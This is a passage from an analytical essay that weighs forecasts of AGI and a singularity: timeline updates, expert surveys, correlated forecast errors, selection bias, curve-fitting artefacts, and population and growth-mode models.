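| Present speedup is 4 times | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present speedup is 1.04 times | 44 | April 2030 |

The last two rows use real estimates. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold speedup in an internal survey, while a METR study found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR considered its result too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The date thus depends more on how useful AI is today than on how good it must become. Today's usefulness can be measured, but estimates from the same year differ widely.

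The full model can also use AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. However, he had guessed the inputs for each method, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between three separate measurements would be.

Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, his median was November 2027 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030.

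In November, the group advanced its dates again. METR had studied AI research inside Anthropic and estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as before, with anything from 1.3 to three times plausible, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones:

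- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** Roughly, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters in the group think this will probably happen in 2027.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI.** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. The group gives this a 35–65% chance before 2028.

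Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. They therefore estimate what is technically possible, and a pause would postpone the dates without proving the forecasts wrong.

The group translated METR's findings into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. In August, even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November. The group then ran several simple extrapolations, which put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also kept only those simulated futures from the August model that matched the new figure, and half of these reached the milestone by February 2027. I would trust the

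The February date seems the least reliable, because it rests on the few runs of a model whose prediction had just been badly wrong, and those runs may match the new figure for the wrong reasons. The group calls its own search for the model's error highly preliminary.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the more basic objection that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, and that going from there to expert ability in every field may require data that AI companies cannot collect quickly. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the speedup, which would mean that some of it came from Anthropic's spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

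### Current forecasts and what they refer to

The most careful survey gives much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

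The institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. For superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, the median was 2047.

People often quote the year 2050 without its condition, that AGI arrives this century. Including the 20% chance that it does not makes the overall median later. A total probability of 50% corresponds to 62.5% of the conditional distribution (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which falls about halfway between 2050 and 2065. This is approximate because the figures are medians of separate answers, not one person's forecast. The survey question was also about when a majority will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after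 it first exists.

Leaders at Google DeepMind expect AGI much sooner. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expects AGI, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. Hassabis has suggested testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. In November, according to Digg, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. By "Minimal AGI", Legg means an AI that can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can, which is a much less demanding standard than deriving general relativity.

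| Milestone | Standard it must meet | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Typical human cognitive abilities | 65% before 2028 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Replaces the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| AGI (Hassabis) | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AGI (expert panel) | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, within a cost limit | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |

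The two groups disagree largely about Tadepalli's question of how quickly automated AI research would lead to ability in everything else. Their definitions do not explain the gap between 2027 and 2050. Apart from the cost limit and the panel's vote, Top-Expert-Dominating AI is the harder of the two milestones, yet the AI Futures Project gives it about an even chance of arriving within little more than a year.

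The gap may be partly due to timing, since the panel answered half a year before METR's study. The panel's short-term forecasts were also too cautious. The median expert expected the best time horizon at 80% reliability to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but a model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. Other groups of experts made the same mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These errors are a reason to move the panel's date earlier, but it is unclear by how much, because the step from benchmarks to whole occupations could still be slow.

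Jin and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by treating AI's history as a series of S-curves. They fitted the cumulative number of well-known AI systems up to 2023 and found that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024 and would fade around 2035–2040 unless there was a fundamental innovation. But the number of systems measures activity rather than ability, and a peak in growth just after the last data point is as hard to estimate as the ceilings of Modis's curves.

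### Fast-growing inputs

Forecasts can also fall in this century without assuming hyperbolic growth, because the inputs to AI are growing unusually fast. Even someone with very little idea of how much input is needed should expect the inputs to pass many of the possible thresholds soon.

Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these raise effective compute slightly more than tenfold a year. Under Moore's law alone, with a doubling every two years, a tenfold increase takes almost seven years.

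This pace cannot last, because much of it comes from larger budgets. A $1 billion training budget that triples every year exceeds $2 trillion after seven years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect growth in both training compute and the number of human researchers to slow.

A simple example, not meant as a forecast, shows the effect. Suppose the threshold for the transition is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 15 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Suppose also that effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year from December 2026 to the end of 2030, and by a quarter of an order a year after that. The probability that the transition has happened by a given date is then the number of orders gained by then, divided by 15.

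Effective compute grows by about 4.1 orders of magnitude by the end of 2030, which gives a 27% probability by then. The median lies at 7.5 orders, and the remaining 3.4 take almost 14 years at the slower rate, so the median date is 2044. All 15 orders are complete in the mid-2070s. Each year of fast growth adds 6.7 percentage points of probability and each later year adds 1.7, so the most probable individual years all come before 2031, although the median is much later.

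| Assumptions | By end of 2030 | Median | By end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 27% | 2044 | 100% |
| Fast growth lasts through 2035 | 27% | 2034 | 100% |
| A quarter of an order a year from the start | 7% | 2056 | 100% |
| Doubling every two years from the start | 4% | 2076 | 74% |
| A tenth of an order a year after 2030 | 27% | 2065 | 74% |
| Threshold anywhere in the next 30 orders | 14% | 2074 | 72% |
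| 20% chance that compute is never enough | 22% | 2052 | 80% |
| 40% chance that compute is never enough | 16% | 2064 | 60% |

Every median in the table falls in this century, but not always because of the fast growth. Even steady growth of a quarter of an order of magnitude a year would cover all 15 orders by 2086. The years of fast growth mainly make the dates earlier, and the width of the range matters just as much. If the chance that compute is never enough were above 50%, there would be no median date.

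Fifteen orders of magnitude is a guess, but it roughly matches the gap between the largest known training runs of 2025, which used between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, and Cotra's figure for evolution, which is 14 or 15 orders higher. Spreading the probability evenly over that range is harder to defend. Someone impressed by current systems would put more of the probability in the next few orders, and AI that speeds up its own development would cross those orders faster.

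Detailed forecasts have the same lopsided shape. Lifland's August forecast put the chance of the Automated Coder arriving at 10% by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. The chance rises by 40 percentage points in less than three years, then takes four decades to rise by another 40. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project attributed the long tail partly to slower growth in compute and human labour further in the future.

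The argument is weakest where it assumes that one number determines what AI can do. The AI Futures Project itself now finds it "increasingly fraught" to treat training compute that way, and has switched its main display to an index of test results. If AI lacks judgement or experience of the physical world, a thousandfold increase in computing power might not supply it. The rows that include a chance that compute is never enough allow for this only roughly, since AI could also gain what it lacks later rather than never.

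This argument gets weaker if the years of fast growth pass without a transition, unlike a curve fitted to all of history. In the original example, if no transition had happened by the end of 2030, almost 11 orders of magnitude of possible thresholds would remain, and growth from then on would be slow. The median date would then move from 2044 to 2052.

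## How much the agreement among dates proves

Population curves, lists of milestones and trends in computing have all given dates in this century, and many people find that agreement more convincing than any single forecast. Courts reason the same way about witnesses. If three strangers each describe a blue car, there probably was one, even if none of them had a good view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, applies this reasoning to AI. It finds that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and that this consistency "across independent methods strengthens the signal", though all the methods have serious limitations.

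This argument from convergence has four premises:

1. The dates agree more closely than they would by chance.
2. They refer to the same event.
3. The forecasters reached them independently.
4. The published dates are typical of what informed people expect.

The agreement among dates would prove much less if the forecasts were about different events, if the forecasters had influenced one another, or if only forecasts with dates in this century had been collected.

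### How closely the dates agree

The dates have to agree much more closely than "this century" for their agreement to be impressive, because a century is a wide range. Anyone who wrote in 2000 that the transition would come within a hundred years put it in the 21st century, whatever their reasons. When Donald Michie polled the audience of a lecture series at University College London in 1972, most respondents thought that something like human-level machine intelligence would take at least 50 years, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). That already meant 2022 or later.

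The best evidence on expert opinion comes from surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which covered two milestones. *High-level machine intelligence* exists when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* is possible when machines can do the same for every occupation. Both milestones depend on what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

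The table also includes the 2016 round, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports that earlier survey, which used a different definition and different experts. For Grace's surveys, each date is the year when the average probability reaches 50%.

| Survey | Responses | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
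|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | – | 2040–2050 | – |
| Grace, 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| Grace, 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| Grace, 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The dates have moved both later and earlier. The date for machine intelligence was later in 2016 than in Müller and Bostrom's survey, hardly changed for six years, and then moved earlier by 13 years in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT came out. The date for full automation moved later by 26 years and then earlier by 48.

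Grace's team ran another survey round in December 2024 and published the report in September 2026. In one result that Todd highlights, more than a thousand researchers estimated that AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054, four years later than the 2023 round had estimated. AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. A large survey can measure very precisely what researchers believe, but on this question they seem to have been wrong by almost three decades.

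### Whether they refer to the same event

In Grace's 2023 survey, respondents put full automation of labour 69 years later than machines that can do every task, and every earlier round had a gap of more than sixty years. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the two milestones should have nearly the same date. If anything, full automation of labour should come first.

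The questions about tasks and occupations described almost the same event, but the answers gave dates on either side of the year 2100. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about real jobs may have made automation seem harder. Some people may also have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

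Smaller changes of wording also affect the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the year by which they expected a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of the milestone, and the other half gave its probability by certain years. An even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. Each round used both wordings equally, so this difference does not explain the shift from 2060 to 2047, but it suggests that many respondents had no firm date in mind.

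A single date also leaves out how much the respondents disagreed. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that opinion on full automation was split. Many people thought it almost certain by 2100 and many others thought it almost impossible by then, so a date of 2116 matches neither group's view. Adamczewski combined the two milestones and got a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of the experts put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

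Adamczewski also found that the 2047 result received far more coverage than the 2116 result from the same survey. Someone who follows the news could therefore easily conclude that experts agree on mid-century.

Experts can put nearly identical milestones 69 years apart, so forecasters who name the same year for events as different as infinite population, infinite output and AGI may not agree about anything.

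### What shared errors do to the evidence

Averaging many forecasts reduces error because some people guess too early and others too late. It does nothing about a mistake that everyone makes. Suppose that n forecasts each have an error with variance σ² (the average squared error, assuming no overall bias), and that the correlation between any two errors is r. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. The sum of the errors has n variances, each σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each r·σ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

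σ²·(1 + (n − 1)·r)/n

With m unrelated forecasts, the variance of the average would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasts that the n correlated ones are worth:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)·r)

Twenty forecasts with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 20/12.4, or about 1.6. Adding more hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r.

| Correlation | 5 forecasts | 20 forecasts | 2,778 forecasts |
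|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 2,778 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Shared errors also make a group of forecasts look more accurate than it is. Suppose forecasts typically miss by 30 years. If 60% of the variance in their errors comes from a mistake that everyone shares, the dates will typically fall only about 19 years from their average (30 × √0.4). At 90%, that drops to about 9.5 years, although each forecast is as likely to be badly wrong as before. We can't tell from the dates alone whether forecasts cluster because they are accurate or because they share a mistake.

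Nobody knows the true correlation between forecasts of the transition (0.6 is only an illustration), but it is unlikely to be small. Roodman's series for world output is mostly a population series, and Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil all relied on the same trend in hardware. Newer forecasts share even more. Lifland and colleagues report that in November 2026 every forecaster in the AI Futures Project came to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, largely because of a single measurement, METR's estimate of the pace of research at Anthropic.

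The methods that Sarma and colleagues call independent have a similar problem. AI researchers read about models of computing power, and people who bet in prediction markets read about both the models and the researchers' views. All of them saw ChatGPT. If the same news moved everyone's dates, the shifts together count as one piece of evidence, though possibly a very strong one. Sarma and colleagues themselves observe that current forecasting relies on a narrow set of methods and disciplines.

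Forecasts that can already be checked show that different groups can make the same error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three well-known AI tests. The experts on the institute's 2026 panel were also too cautious about METR's time horizons. They forecast 3.4 hours, close to the superforecasters' 3.5 and the public's 3. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and all three groups may simply have roughly doubled it.

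### Who publishes a date

People who expect no transition, or none for several centuries, have little reason to publish a date for one, and their view is less likely to interest publishers and journalists. A collection of published dates therefore leaves out most of the people who disagree.

An invented example shows how much selective publication can exaggerate agreement. Suppose that of 1,000 people who have thought about the question, 300 expect the transition this century, 100 expect it later, and 600 think it will never happen or have no idea. If a fifth of those who expect it this century publish a date, and a twentieth of those who expect it later do, there will be 60 published dates in this century and 5 after it. About 92% of published dates would fall in this century, although only 30% of the people expected the transition by then.

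The share among real predictions is about the same as in the example. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950, and only seven gave a year after 2100. The example doesn't prove that selection produced this figure, but it shows that the figure could arise even if most people didn't expect human-level AI by 2100.

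The wording of a question can also limit which dates forecasters give. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so panelists could not answer with a date after that.

Surveys can avoid much of this by choosing beforehand whom to ask. In 2023 Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals, without mentioning AI risk, and 15% replied. When someone answered "never", the team entered 100 million years, so the most sceptical answers counted. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply. This group also expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than others did, so this bias makes the survey's date slightly too late. But the survey covers only people who chose to work on AI, perhaps because they expected it to matter.

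Opinions differ greatly between groups. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Optimists may be more likely to join an AI company, though the staff also see more of the technology. By Todd's count, company leaders have recently forecast progress better than most other groups. An unrepresentative group can be right, but its forecasting record is better evidence of that than its members' agreement.

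### Within a lifetime, or twenty years away

A popular explanation for the dates is that forecasters hope to live to see the transition. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed in 1993 that colleagues who predicted that human minds would be copied into computers expected this to happen at about the time they turned seventy. The *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly later named the pattern the *Maes–Garreau law*, after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. In Kelly's version, people predict that a technology they welcome will arrive at the latest date they could still be alive.

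Armstrong and Sotala tested this on the 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the gaps between the two dates had been spread evenly over sixty years, a ten-year window would have contained about 17% of them, so 22% is weak evidence for a law. The test does not rule out the looser claim that people place the transition somewhere within their lifetimes, but that claim is hard to distinguish from a preference for the near future, since a 45-year-old who predicts anything twenty years ahead can expect to see it.

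Armstrong and Sotala did find such a preference. Of the 95 predictions, 34 placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. They also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts made very similar predictions, which people have often repeated as evidence that expertise is useless here. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they had misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. As a result, I. J. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil were each counted as both experts and non-experts.

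Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them, using an edited version of the data.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

After the correction, every group except the last still favored 10 to 25 years, though some groups are very small. People who work on AGI gave the earliest dates, as one would expect if optimists are more likely to enter the field.

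Armstrong and Sotala also noted that 15 predictions which had already failed looked much like the rest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only short-range predictions could have failed already. A prediction made in 1970, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if it gave a date less than 42 years ahead.

The preference weakens the argument from convergence. If everyone always predicted that the transition was twenty years away, every forecast made from 1981 to 2080 would give a date in the 21st century. The forecasts would agree on the century without containing any information about the transition.

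Such a habit would also make the predicted date a year later every year, and Grace's surveys do not show this. Respondents put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Michie's audience had mostly said 50 years or more. Surveyed researchers seem to respond to events, even if late, so the habit explains the published predictions better than it explains the surveys.

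### Dates that come from the fitting method

Some methods produce a date almost regardless of the data. The simplest hyperbola, a constant divided by the years remaining until the singularity, reaches infinity at a finite date when fitted to any quantity that has grown. If a quantity rises from 100 to 110 in ten years, the hyperbola through those two figures reaches infinity 100 years after the second.

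A more flexible hyperbola, with a constant added, at least needs the data to bend upwards. But exponential growth bends upwards too. Suppose a quantity doubles every decade, from 100 in 1980 to 200 in 1990 and 400 in 2000. The curve

12,000/(2020 − year) − 200

passes exactly through all three points and goes to infinity in 2020. The exponential series would reach only 1,600 that year. Someone who repeated the fit with the figures for 1990, 2000 and 2010 would get 2030, and ten years later 2040. The singularity would always be twenty years away, this time because of the equation rather than anyone's hopes.

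Cam Pedersen's half-joking essay *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026) uses five sets of real data on AI: scores on a general knowledge test, the amount of AI-generated text a dollar buys, the time between major releases, the share of code written by an AI assistant, and the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. Pedersen first fitted a hyperbola to each, with one singular date shared by all five. The fit kept improving as that date moved later, so the computer returned the latest date Pedersen had allowed.

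Pedersen then fitted each measure separately and accepted a singular date only if it fitted better than both earlier and later dates. Only the count of papers passed, with a date in 2034. A reader later pointed out that three of the test scores were wrong. Pedersen corrected them, and the date stayed the same to the millisecond because the scores had never affected it.

The evidence does not support Pedersen's humorous conclusion that machines are improving steadily while human excitement about them accelerates, though testing whether any finite date fits the data better than none is a good idea. Pedersen took the logarithm of the amount of text a dollar buys before fitting, so a straight line means exponential progress. Test scores cannot exceed 100%, and the series for AI-written code had only two points. Even the number of papers may not be growing hyperbolically. The fitted hyperbola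 approaches a straight line as its singular date moves further away, so the test shows only that the count curves upwards, as an exponential also would.

### When agreement would be informative

Agreement among forecasts is evidence of a real process leading to a transition this century only to the extent that agreement would be less likely without one. Suppose someone thinks such a process is equally likely to exist or not. Suppose also that forecasts would agree on this century 95% of the time if it exists, and 80% of the time if it doesn't, because of a preference for near dates, selection and shared trends. Seeing the forecasts agree should then raise the probability that the process exists from 50% to only 54% (0.95/(0.95 + 0.80)).

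If the dates would agree only 20% of the time without a real process behind them, their agreement would raise the probability of such a process to 83%. A second, equally demanding and independent comparison would raise it to 96%. Two such comparisons provide much stronger evidence than a long list of dates that were likely to match anyway.

A demanding test uses a method that can produce a result the forecaster doesn't want. Yakovenko's fit to population data from before 1700 used such a method, and it gave the year 3130. A similar test for AI would require forecasters to agree on a definition beforehand, allow "never" as an answer, and work from different data without seeing each other's results. Someone else should choose the forecasters, so that sceptics are included.

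Measuring how often the forecasters' errors coincide would also help, but it requires questions that can be answered soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group with very early dates, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate over the following year. That accuracy is better evidence of their judgement than the agreement among their long-range dates, because the results could have proved them wrong within months. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for when AI has largely automated more than half of AI research. If groups with different methods and data dated that milestone correctly, and their errors on other questions were mostly unrelated, a shared date for AGI would deserve much more confidence.

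## Whether a forecast must stop where its equation does

Even if everyone accepted a transition date, we still wouldn't know whether anyone can forecast what follows it. People have given three reasons to think nobody can: the equation behind the date has no sensible value afterwards, change near the date becomes too fast to follow, and lesser minds cannot predict greater ones. Only the third reason, which is Vinge's, doesn't depend on growth curves. The first two are weaker than they look.

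### What an infinity shows

No population can be infinite, so an equation that goes to infinity must go wrong before it gets there. After the singular date, the simplest hyperbola gives negative populations. Yakovenko's curve for the years after 1700 is roughly 263 billion divided by the number of years left until 2030, which gives minus 263 billion people in 2031. Both this result and the infinity in 2030 show only that the equation leaves out something that matters near the singular date, so the infinity is not evidence about what people can know of 2031.

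Physicists faced this situation with early models of the atom, as *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (Hut, 2017) describes. In these models, electrons circled a nucleus like planets around the sun. According to the physics of the time, a circling electron radiates energy, so it should spiral into the nucleus in about a hundred-billionth of a second. If both are points, the distance between them shrinks to zero and the attraction becomes infinite. Physicists concluded that the models were wrong, not that atoms were singularities or that nobody could ever know what electrons do near a nucleus. Over the next few decades they replaced the models with quantum theory.

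A simplified calculation shows how the new theory removed the infinity. In quantum theory, squeezing an electron into a smaller space gives it more energy of motion. If it stays within a distance r of the nucleus, its total energy is roughly

E = a/r² − b/r

where a and b are constants. The second term is the electrical attraction. On its own it would let the energy fall forever as r shrinks. The first term grows faster than the second at small distances, so the energy is lowest at r = 2a/b, which for hydrogen is about 0.05 nanometres, close to the real size of the atom. At a hundred times that distance, the new term is only 0.5% as large as the attraction. Someone who had studied electrons only from far away would hardly have noticed it.

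The example refutes the claim that prediction has to stop where an equation does, but it doesn't show that anyone will find the missing term in time. Physicists had decades and could repeat their experiments on as many atoms as they liked, whereas the transition may happen only once. Hut also goes too far in dismissing all predictions of a technological singularity on these grounds. His example of a technological trend, Moore's law, is exponential and never reaches infinity, and Good's argument doesn't use a fitted curve.

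### Black holes and their horizons

Vinge's comparison with a black hole is often put in terms of an event horizon, but a black hole's singularity and its event horizon are different places. The singularity is at the centre, where general relativity, the standard theory of gravity, fails, giving an infinite density. The event horizon, the point of no return, lies further out, where the theory still works. The theory predicts, for instance, that anyone who fell into the black hole in the middle of our galaxy would reach its centre within about a minute of crossing the horizon. People outside could never receive a report of this part of the fall, but they can calculate it beforehand.

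An event horizon therefore limits observation rather than prediction. For history, this gives no special reason for pessimism about forecasting the transition, because nobody can observe any future event, including tomorrow's weather. A prediction horizon would exist only where the known regularities stop working, as they do at the centre of a black hole. Even there, Hut explains, physicists use "singularity" as shorthand for a core that present theory cannot describe but a better theory probably will.

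Some philosophical critics go further and recommend dropping the term "singularity" altogether. They argue that the word has a literal meaning, a metaphorical one or none. Taken literally, a singularity is a by-product of the mathematics that probably never occurs in nature. Used as a metaphor for radical technological change, the word goes beyond the data, which also fit other outcomes. If the word means nothing, then neither does the claim that a singularity is coming. Writers like Chalmers, who describe runaway growth but expect physical limits to stop it, would have to choose between the literal and the metaphorical meaning.

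That demand seems too strict. Someone could predict that output will grow hyperbolically until it is a thousand times today's and then level off, without believing in infinity or using a metaphor. The point about the data is stronger, because the same history fits several futures. But that is a reason to compare forecasts of what comes next, which several of the people who fitted the curves have made.

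### What the curve-fitters expect afterwards

Johansen and Sornette, who date the singularity to 2052 ± 10, think the change of regime has already begun. In real systems, friction and finite size round off a singularity, so growth starts to slow before the predicted date. They put the peak in population growth at 1970, about 80 years early, but that gap is only 4% of the two thousand years their data cover. They describe several possible futures. In one, environmental damage brings a severe recession, perhaps with rich communities living behind fortifications. In another, people settle into a balance with nature and value knowledge above material wealth. People might also colonise other planets, which could start a new acceleration and lead to another singularity, probably centuries later.

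The two physicists present these scenarios as guesses. The equation does not favour any of them, and they differ even on whether growth stops. The physicists' firmest claim still leaves almost everything open. It is that no innovation of the familiar kind can prolong the present era, because such innovations drove the curve upwards.

Korotayev is more definite and expects a long slowdown. He thinks the singular date of the milestones, 2027 or 2029, marks an inflection point, after which the pace of change falls. His main reason is an analogy with population, which left its hyperbola decades before the singular date. He puts the turning point for both population and world output at about 1973, and thinks the milestones began to slow early too. He also quotes David LePoire, who argues that if change follows an S-curve, and three great phases (life, humanity and technological civilization) have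 brought us to its midpoint, then three more phases should follow.

LePoire's count assumes that the second half of the curve mirrors the first, which data from the first half cannot show. Korotayev's analogy is also incomplete, because population growth slowed when people chose to have fewer children, and there is no equally clear reason for major innovations to become rarer. He does cite many studies that found slower economic and technological growth in recent decades, but he wrote in 2018, eight years before METR estimated that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled.

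### Replacing the infinity with a peak

Yakovenko changed the equation itself, much as quantum theory changed the model of the atom. His corrected curve is approximately

N = C/√((2030 − t)² + τ²)

where C is 263 billion and τ is 32 years. Three centuries before 2030, τ changes the result by less than 1%. In 2000, it lowers the population from 8.8 to 6.0 billion, close to the actual 6.1 billion. In 2030, the square root is simply 32, so population reaches a peak instead of going to infinity. Yakovenko's full fit puts the peak at 8.23 billion people, followed by a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062.

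Population has already passed Yakovenko's predicted peak, about five years early. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives United Nations figures of 8.232 billion for 2025 and a projected 8.301 billion for July 2026. Yakovenko used World Bank data and warned that the fit might not apply to the UN's numbers, but the two sources differed by only about 0.03 billion in 2023, less than half of the 0.07 billion by which the 2026 figure exceeds the peak. The growth rate is further off. On Yakovenko's curve, population should be growing by about 0.4% a year in 2026, but the UN projects 0.83%, and still 0.5% in 2046. A delay of a decade or two matters a lot for a forecast of the next few decades, even though, as Yakovenko says, it would hardly matter on the scale of human history.

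The fall after 2030 has even less support, because the formula makes it almost a mirror image of the rise, with the population of 2062 back at its 1998 level. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza had rounded off the same hyperbola by limiting the yearly increase in population instead of population itself. His curve levels off and never falls. Yakovenko rejects it because it puts the largest yearly increase at the singular date, whereas the increase peaked long before 2030. The objection is fair, but it does not confirm the mirror image. Corrections that match the same hyperbola in the distant past can predict quite different futures, and choosing between them takes evidence about births and deaths.

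Demographers divide people by age and estimate how many in each group will have children or die. Everyone who will be over 60 in 2087 is already alive, so part of a forecast for that year is fairly secure. The UN (2024) expects world population to peak in the mid-2080s. A more recent model by Fernández-Villaverde and a colleague at Northwestern University puts the peak in 2056, according to a Chinese news report (红星新闻, *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年*, 2026).

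| Forecast | Peak year | Population at peak | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yakovenko | 2030 | 8.23 billion | 5.82 billion in 2062 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and colleague | 2056 | 9.0 billion | Decline |
| UN | Mid-2080s | 10.3 billion | 10.2 billion in 2100 |

The forecast dates for the peak differ by more than fifty years, but the forecast sizes differ by only a quarter. Von Foerster's singular date in November 2026 comes from a division by zero in his formula and has no effect on the demographers' methods. In the same month, IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) announced a study by Samir KC that explores population and human capital in 200 countries and territories up to 2300. Nobody can check a figure for 2300 yet, and projections of this kind assume that human choices and biology will keep determining births and deaths. A radical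 change in AI or medicine could make that assumption false.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson avoided the infinity from the start by treating history as a few long periods of exponential growth, which he called growth modes, each far faster than the one before. His data were 54 estimates of world output going back two million years, most of them really estimates of population. The best hyperbola missed the data by 10% on average and went to infinity in 2004. A combination of three modes missed by 1.7% and stays finite at every date. The combination has more adjustable constants, so it was bound to fit better, but it shows that the data do not require a singular date.

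Hanson estimated the next mode by assuming that the jump in speed would resemble earlier ones. He used the growth of animal brains as a stand-in for the period before there was an economy.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

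Dividing 6.3 years by these ratios gives an economic doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041. Within six years, the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

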